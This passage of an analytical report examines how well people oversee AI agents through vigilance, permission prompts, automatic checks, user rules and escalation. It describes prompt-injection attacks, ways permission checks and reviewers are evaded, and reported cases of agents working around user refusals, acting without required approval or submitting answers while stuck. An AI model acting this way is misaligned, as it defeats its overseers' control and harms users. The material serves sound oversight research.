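An agent can also mislead its user because an attacker has tampered with what it reads, remembers or uses. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people, who each worked with compromised agents on three realistic tasks. In one task, hidden text in a CV distorted the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

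Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed, and 2.7% could describe the attack correctly. A reminder beside every response raised the share who noticed to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%.

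These rates are inexact because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. In one place it counts 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack, but even by that count, 72% did not notice one. The participants were trying to finish a task and did not know the study was about security, so it is a fairly good measure of ordinary use but a poor one of dedicated watching.

Technical expertise did not help. IT professionals who saw the general warning noticed 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for other users, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some participants checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest.

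Even an attentive user can miss an agent's errors, because the user often sees only what the agent displays. A Level 2 driver, by contrast, can compare what the car does with the road. If an agent has inflated a price and gives a sensible reason for its recommendation, a careful reader of the screen has little evidence of the error and would have to look up the price elsewhere.

### What experienced users do

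Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best figures on how people oversee agents they use every day, which laboratory studies cannot show. The figures are for Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, with no manual approval of the agent's actions, in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

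Anthropic thinks newer users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have moved from approving actions to supervising the agent, and their higher interruption rate suggests that they are paying attention.

But the figures would also fit users who have mostly stopped watching and notice only what is obvious. The news site The Decoder made less of the increase than Anthropic did, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Someone who no longer approves actions has to interrupt to make any correction, including one that a newer user would make by refusing a prompt. The change of settings would therefore cause some increase in interruptions even if users' attention stayed the same or fell.

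The reasons people interrupt an agent do not establish how well they watch it. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading the log. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

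Anthropic offers other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. The auto-approval and interruption figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by publication in February. Such heavy users may also have been unusually confident from the start.

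The largest gap in the data is the number of errors that nobody interrupted. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and about 29 of those interruptions (32%) each catch a serious error. The user caught nearly all the serious errors if the agent made 30, but only about one in seven if it made 200, and the interruption rate is 9% in both cases.

A falling intervention rate would be just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

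Other studies give some reason to doubt that experience with agents makes people better at watching them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at resolving silent defects. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners resolved 17% of these defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In interviews before the experiment, one user described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, and another said they seldom looked at what an agent was doing unless it was failing. Experienced users probably do step in when they notice a problem, but these results suggest that they miss many problems that are hard to notice.

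How long an agent works also affects how well people can watch it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch from start to finish. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour it took for a clear vigilance decrement to appear in Mackworth's experiments.

### One person, several agents

People who find watching tedious may start a second agent while the first one works. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of 12 participants said they wanted to leave an agent running, do something else and come back to review the result.

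Watching several agents means looking at each in turn, and an error can do its harm while the person is looking elsewhere. If the person spends equal time on each agent, and a warning sign stays on the screen until they see it, then:

*share of errors seen in time = (seconds per look + seconds before harm) ÷ (number of agents × seconds per look)*

The share cannot exceed 100%. With looks of 30 seconds, an invented figure, the results are:

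| Agents | Harm follows 10 seconds after the first sign | Harm follows after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 75% |
| 8 | 17% | 38% |

The person still has to recognise the error. If they recognise 60% of the errors they see in time, someone with four agents would stop only 20% of the fast errors. The real figure could be lower, because the log may scroll past the error before the person returns, and they need time to remember what each agent was doing.

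Each of Waymo's remote staff can cover dozens of vehicles because the cars request help, whereas a person watching several agent logs has to notice problems without being alerted.

The participants in that first study ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI. Together, people and agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that hit technical trouble or ran out of time. They failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, but in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. A wrong total is harder to spot than a wrong item in a cart because it looks much like a right one. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study does not show how much doing three at once contributed to the errors. Nine participants also found the agent's record of its work too long or repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after looking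 away.

### Summaries, alerts and checkpoints

A better display might help when logs are too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary on another 12 people, who had to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. A list of the task's requirements did best, and a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

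The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 participants. People found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a different summary, which stated the combined effect of an agent's steps. The 80 participants decided whether to approve actions rather than watching a live run. They approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with the summary and 32.5% with a chronological log of the same facts. The adjusted estimate of the summary's effect ranges from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about four, so the summary may have made no difference.

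Alerts seem to help most when the person can check them easily. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed a manipulated web search from 9.8% to 50%, but the share who noticed a manipulated travel booking rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Such an alert also changes the person's job from watching the agent (supervision) to being ready to respond when alerted (receptivity).

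A checkpoint can work by breaking the routine, as Mackworth's telephone calls did, but the effect may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists behavioural monitoring, which means measuring how well people's oversight is working, as one remedy. An employer could do this by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and counting how many the watcher stops. The employer would know how many errors it had planted, whereas Anthropic's interruption rates have no known number of errors to be compared with.

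## Approving actions one by one

When an agent needs approval for each action, the person overseeing it does not have to decide when to check its work. But the agent may stop and wait for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always over harmless actions.

### From proposed action to click

A permission prompt usually works like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system).
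2. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, compares the action with its rules, which may allow it, refuse it or require consent.
3. If the action needs consent, the harness pauses the agent and shows the person the command.
4. The person allows the action once, allows it and similar ones from then on, or refuses.
5. The harness runs the action or reports the refusal to the model, and the agent carries on.

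*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules for shell commands check the text of a command, not what it will do. A rule against the usual delete command does not stop a short Python program from deleting the same files.

After a user refuses an action, the agent may try another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The paper suggests letting users specify whether they mean "do not do this" or "do not pursue this approach at all".

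Claude Code asked users to approve actions by default until August 2026. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, where an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for the change. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March the company had put the figure at 93%. Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in one week, according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026).

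Approval fatigue differs from the vigilance decrement because the person notices the prompt but clicks without reading it properly. They have learned from experience that prompts are nearly always harmless, much as drivers learn to expect no hazards from a reliable car. Each prompt also takes time. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

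A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions.

Anthropic therefore compares prompts with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people do object when they get something they can understand and have reason to read, but a plan also contains more to object to. If people independently had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user wants to change a detail.

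Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, for example by permitting every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with all tools trusted to run without approval, although the agent asked before only 15.8% of its tool calls.

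Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about how they handle permission requests, and could choose more than one answer. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people who approve requests by habit may not notice that they do.

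*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code later may not reveal the harm from such an action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

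Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about the dangers would make them review actions more closely.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

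The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only the check caught and how many only the tester caught, so subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Check caught it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
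| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows how well people worked as a backstop for the check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people too. Adding the person's refusals to the check's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

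Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but it cannot explain why so many testers approved dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, or may never have meant to read the prompts.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points, rather than following one person as they tired. Unless the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw the command, those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

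### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran the experiment before making its own check the default, and it chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who could lose the only copy of a project might read more carefully. But a real developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, and the testers at least knew they were in a study. These differences could make the real rate higher or lower, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands at work.

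People have refused a much larger share of bad requests in experiments where such requests were common. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe, and people who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people from outside the software industry a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. Those who had to decide on each action separately refused about 60% of the seven. The three studies used different tasks, but the pattern is consistent with people catching a smaller share of bad requests when they are rare.

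Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

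The automatic check's miss rate also depends on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real traffic, in particular because the check did not monitor file edits. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

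The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that people approve most dangerous commands in a long run of harmless ones, because the gap is so large and the usage data also suggest this.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

More attention would not help with a prompt that omits what matters. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to. They judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

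In one example, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a chained shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. A short command can be just as hard to assess. A request to run a project's setup program looks routine, but the program may contain any code, including code that reads the user's passwords.

The reports can't show how often approval fails, since people seldom complain publicly about a prompt that worked. Approval problems also contributed to fewer reports than the model's mistakes (168) or failures of the harness (218). But the reports do show why "read the prompt" is weak advice.

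### When asking more often makes an agent less safe

Fatigue has a consequence that is easy to miss: a harmless prompt can use up attention that a later, dangerous one needs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, the capacity *C*, and then gets worse:

*reliability at review n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2*

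With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. The share caught then falls to 60% at the 45th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a fairly good filter chooses which ones to show the reviewer, picking the most suspicious first. The table uses invented numbers for the filter and spreads the dangerous actions evenly among the prompts. The last column replaces Turan's curve with a crude version of Anthropic's results, in which people catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

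| Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Stopped, Turan's curve | Stopped, Anthropic's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 9 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

In both columns, 40 prompts do better than 10, because 10 leave out too many dangerous actions, and better than 200, because the reviewer gets tired. Choosing the best number helps less when the reviewer is worse.

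Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, of which 83 called for approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy required approval for 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while requiring approval for every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy required approval for 72%. The policies required approval this often because most of the actions were dangerous, so an agent doing ordinary work should presumably need it much less often.

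An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, a policy that required approval for 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A policy that required approval for 26% kept the attacker out until there were about 100 routine actions.

The result depends on how well the filter selects dangerous actions. If it chose 40 of the 200 actions at random, it would include only two of the ten dangerous ones on average, and Turan's reviewer would stop 1.9. Asking about all 200 would then be better, however tired the reviewer became. Reducing prompts is safe only if the harness can identify which actions need review, and a language model could not do this reliably on Turan's hard cases.

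The decline is also an assumption, because Turan did not fit the curve to data from real people. Turan describes the work as a reason to run a human study. The model also leaves out breaks, which would probably refresh a reviewer. The model is best read as an argument that more prompts *can* do harm, not as a guide to how many an agent should show.

### Plans, consequences and undo

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. Users who chose prompts did not always get them. With one permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals, and none combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

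The simplest way to cut prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can access. A developer can then let it run commands there without approving each one. Anthropic describes this as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, and some harnesses then prompt the user to approve rerunning the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated requests push users to switch the sandbox off.

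Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one that the person can follow. The shop owner can understand "Delete the old database once the copy is complete" but may not understand the command that does it. The high rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But a plan cannot show that the agent will later match addresses to the wrong customers, so plan approval works best alongside some control on the agent's actions.

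Prompts can also explain more. Hossain and colleagues use the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the earlier step shows what is wrong. The experiment compared four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
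|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. As the previous section noted, the further gain from stating the combined effect may be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took people about twice as long as the short description. At 60 prompts a day, a reviewer would spend 33 minutes on prompts that state the combined effect, compared with 16 on short descriptions. Each person in the experiment made only 12 decisions, so it is unclear whether anyone would still read the fuller prompts at the end of a long day. Systems that use fuller prompts therefore need to show fewer of them.

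For reversible actions, the harness can let the agent act without asking and let the person undo the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents did as well as usual, with fewer interruptions.

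This lets the person judge what a command did instead of the command itself, which is much easier. But it cannot undo sending an email or leaking a password to an attacker, and a long list of changes at the end could become another thing people accept without reading. Salerno and colleagues suggest using the remaining prompts to tell users whether they can reverse an action, and how.

### Rules written in advance

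Another remedy is to have users write a rule once, such as "never delete anything", which the harness would apply without asking again. In August 2026, Yan tested whether this protects people better by having 113 participants supervise the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands.

One group had to approve or reject each action. In another, an automatic reviewer let some actions through and asked participants about the rest, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

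| Design | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, its rate of blocking excess actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automatic review was less certain. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

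The main reason is that people seldom used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. Every private-data action in the simulated day went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

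The reason this group approved so often when asked is less clear. Selection could explain part of it, because people who chose "never" blocked those actions without seeing a prompt, which left more permissive people to answer. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

An "excess" action was not necessarily harmful. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved. No one's real money or messages were at risk. The study is therefore good evidence that an "ask" rule protects people only as well as they answer its prompts, but weak evidence against rules in general.

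In the middle row, automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still prompted people about every excess action, but they did not refuse more of those actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. If so, cutting prompts would help developers who face hundreds but do little for someone who sees a dozen a day.

Yan suggests that the software propose narrower rules based on what a person repeatedly approves, such as messages to one recipient, and ask the person to confirm them. However, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it is poor evidence of what someone wants. The user would need to review a proposed rule at least as carefully as the prompts it replaces.

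### Which prompts are worth keeping

The value of a prompt depends on how much harm it could prevent as well as on how often it works. The results so far therefore don't by themselves justify removing prompts altogether, even if people catch only 5% of what an automatic check misses.

Suppose one in 1,000 changes to a company's live database would cause $50,000 of damage, and a person asked to approve each change catches 5% of the bad ones. Each approval prompt then prevents $2.50 of damage on average. If answering it takes 30 seconds, it costs 50 cents at $60 an hour. For edits to a scratch file, suppose one in 10,000 does $500 of damage and the person catches 15% of the bad ones. Each of those prompts prevents less than one cent of damage on average for the same cost. These invented figures show how a weak safeguard can be worth having for a few actions and a waste of time for the rest.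 The scratch-file prompts also do harm if they make the person less likely to read the database prompt.

Wang and colleagues give a reason for approval prompts that does not depend on how alert people are. Whether an action is right depends partly on things only the user knows. An automatic check may confirm that the shop's agent has permission to delete the old database and that the plan mentions it. But the check cannot account for the owner's accountant still needing the old records unless someone has supplied that information. A better model would not supply it either, but a prompt gives the owner a chance to do so.

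They also argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may be able to mislead a second model that checks it. This worry is reasonable, though the experiments suggest that an attacker can also easily get past a person clicking through prompts. When they surveyed products in April 2026, they found no deployed system that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default four months later, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

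People already seem inclined to divide their attention this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. A harness could support this by asking only about actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse. Its prompt could look different from any other and show what the user would lose. Before the agent deletes the database, for example, the prompt could show the number of customer records and the date of the last backup, and require the owner to type the database's name.

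## When the person only answers what is escalated

The owner of the small online shop could go to lunch while the agent moves the customer records, leaving it to ask for help when needed. If the agent finds two customers with the same email address, it can ask whether to merge them, or it can guess. If it guesses, the owner has no question to answer, however attentive they are. The owner can therefore help only when the agent asks, just as the alert rate limits how much the driver can help in a Level 3 car.

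### The price of a question and the price of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this decision as a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice is right. If the agent acts, it costs nothing when it is right and the full price of an error when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. If it asks, the person spends some time on the question whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore:

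*ask when (1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking*

Rearranging this gives a threshold:

*ask when p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)*

Suppose a wrong merge costs the shop $200 to repair and a question costs $5 of the owner's time. The threshold is then 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%.

| Chance that the agent is right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
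| 90% | $20 | $5 | Ask |
| 95% | $10 | $5 | Ask |
| 97.5% | $5 | $5 | Either |
| 99% | $2 | $5 | Act |

The agent can only apply the rule to its own estimate of *p*. If it is right 95% of the time but estimates 99%, it will act without asking. Over 100 such decisions, its errors will cost $1,000 on average, whereas asking every time would cost $500. The opposite mistake costs less here. An agent that is right 99% of the time but estimates 95% will ask needlessly, wasting an average of $3 per question.

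How sure an agent should be before acting without asking depends on how much an error would cost. The agent should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure when an error would cost $50,000, but it can act when it is more than 50% sure if the error would cost only $10.

The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible one. If the helper is right with probability *q*, asking carries its own risk of an error, and the threshold becomes:

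*ask when p < q − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)*

The same formula should work for a human helper. If the shop owner answers correctly 96% of the time, the threshold drops from 97.5% to 93.5%, and an agent that is 95% sure should act without asking. An owner who answers from a phone in a restaurant may well do worse than 96%. The formula also treats *q* as the same for every question, but the cases that are hard for an agent may be hard for people too.

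### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions people had already made, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers varied *p* by telling the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind.

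Every model escalated fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. By the rule above, the first threshold is right when an error is about twice as bad as asking a question, and the second when it is about 11 times as bad. A company that swapped one model for the other would therefore change its agent's threshold without meaning to.

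The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This inferred estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was close to its real accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but it was 38 points too low for some types of case and 27 points too high for others. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate less for some other reason when the figure is missing.

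Instructions helped some models. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time when an error counted as four times as bad as a question. Telling it this weighting, or letting it reason at length, changed that rate by less than two percentage points, but doing both raised it to 79%. Further training on worked examples brought the rate close to 100%, even on film preferences, which the training had left out.

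That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts still stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. Its score fell to about 84% across a range of costs, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one ratio. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate *p*, which an agent moving a database would have to do because nobody gives it a figure. Shaikh similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that a better-calibrated estimate reduces costs more than a cleverer rule for using it.

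### Hiding information from a coding agent

Agents often need help because their instructions are incomplete, and a test with complete instructions cannot measure that need. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that good models could already solve and planted three to five gaps in each by removing necessary facts, making requirements ambiguous, or adding contradictions. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database but isn't told how quick a stop must be. Another task is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

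The agent has a tool for putting questions to a simulated human, played by another language model. If a question is about one of the planted gaps, the tool returns the missing fact; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without the tool, so that an agent could not pass by guessing instead of asking.

Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of them when it had just the description of a database task and 61% when it could explore the database. A user therefore cannot settle everything by inviting questions at the start.

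The benchmark scores an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. The first row below is Trinh and colleagues' example of a task with five gaps, and the other two are invented. The last column gives the total cost at $5 per question and $200 per missed gap, as in the shop example.

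| Agent | Questions | Gaps found | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 50 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% | $450 |
| Asks once | 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% | $805 |
| Asks well | 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $225 |

The agent that asks once scores higher on Ask-F1 than the agent that asks about everything, although at these prices it costs the owner nearly twice as much. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever a question or a mistake costs. It is a fair way to compare models in general, but someone choosing an agent for risky work should look at recall separately.

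The models in the paper solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had complete information, but 4% to 24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. The scoring makes this drop steeper, because an agent must fill every gap in its information to pass. By a rough calculation, an agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found gaps at that rate and solved 39% of the database tasks.

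The models also failed in different ways, since noticing a gap and asking about it are separate steps. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but often too broadly to get an answer. Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, according to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark.

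Training can improve both a model's questions and its success rate. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each relevant question, penalised it a third as much for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward at the end for the share of gaps in the instructions it had found. Both measures improved on tasks it had not seen. The improvement in questions also carried over between fields. A model trained only on database tasks asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. However, every task in the benchmark contains gaps, so the results cannot show whether the trained model would ask no questions when its instructions were complete.

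### What newer models do

Models have improved quickly on this test. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the benchmark's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33, well above the paper's best result of 24%, so the ranking's scores are not directly comparable with the paper's. Within the ranking, though, the top score was about twice that of Opus 4.6.

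The software around a model also affects whether it asks for help. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from the benchmark in commercial coding products in May. With stronger instructions to ask, OpenAI's Codex solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. The best set of instructions for Claude Code raised its success only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code than to a demand that it ask. A model's good score in one product is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

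It is still hard for AI agents to ask about the right things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four recent models 43 planning problems, such as assigning passengers to vehicles, and left out facts that only the person in charge knew. Only some of these facts changed the best plan. In one problem, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which makes no difference because the best plan already gets it back in time. A mathematical solver sorted the facts exactly by checking whether the same plan was best with and without each one.

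The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of problems, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The test is harsher than working in most offices, because the person answers only questions about a specific item. A real dispatcher might mention vehicle 1 if asked, "Is there anything else I should know?"

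### How often agents ask at work

In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

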